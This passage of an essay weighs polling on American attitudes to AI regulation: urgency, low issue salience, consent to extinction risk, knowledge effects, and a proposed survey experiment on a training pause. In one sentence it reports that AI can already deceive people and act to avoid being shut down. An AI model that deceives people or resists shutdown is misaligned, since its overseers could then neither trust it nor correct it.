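These surveys suggest that American politicians have considerable room to restrict AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle it well. In a Fox News poll in May, 77 per cent of voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

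But politicians may also be able to ignore these views without losing many votes. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely. An industry that spends heavily on elections could have more influence on Congress than a large majority with little interest in the subject.

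Public opinion also matters because AI developers expose people to a risk they cannot avoid by refusing to use the product. Widespread opposition is good evidence that the public has not consented to that risk. But that opposition does not settle what governments should do, since people waiting for new medicines have not consented to a delay either, and an American majority cannot consent for the rest of the world.

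Consent also means more when people understand what they are accepting. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 79 per cent of people with high scores on a test of AI knowledge considered possible extinction from superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48 per cent of those with low scores. Learning about AI might make people more cautious, but people who had heard about AI's dangers would also tend to score higher, because they earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually likely to support unrestricted development.

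Polls can show what people would accept under stated conditions, but not whether a rule would work. Respondents cannot know whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre, how quickly safety research would progress during a pause or whether China would join one. A pollster could describe a two-year ban on larger training runs that left existing models available, then tell one randomly chosen group that China would join, another that China would continue its own runs, and a third that some medical treatments would arrive two years later. The differences between the groups would show how much of the support for a pause depends on people expecting it to have no drawbacks.
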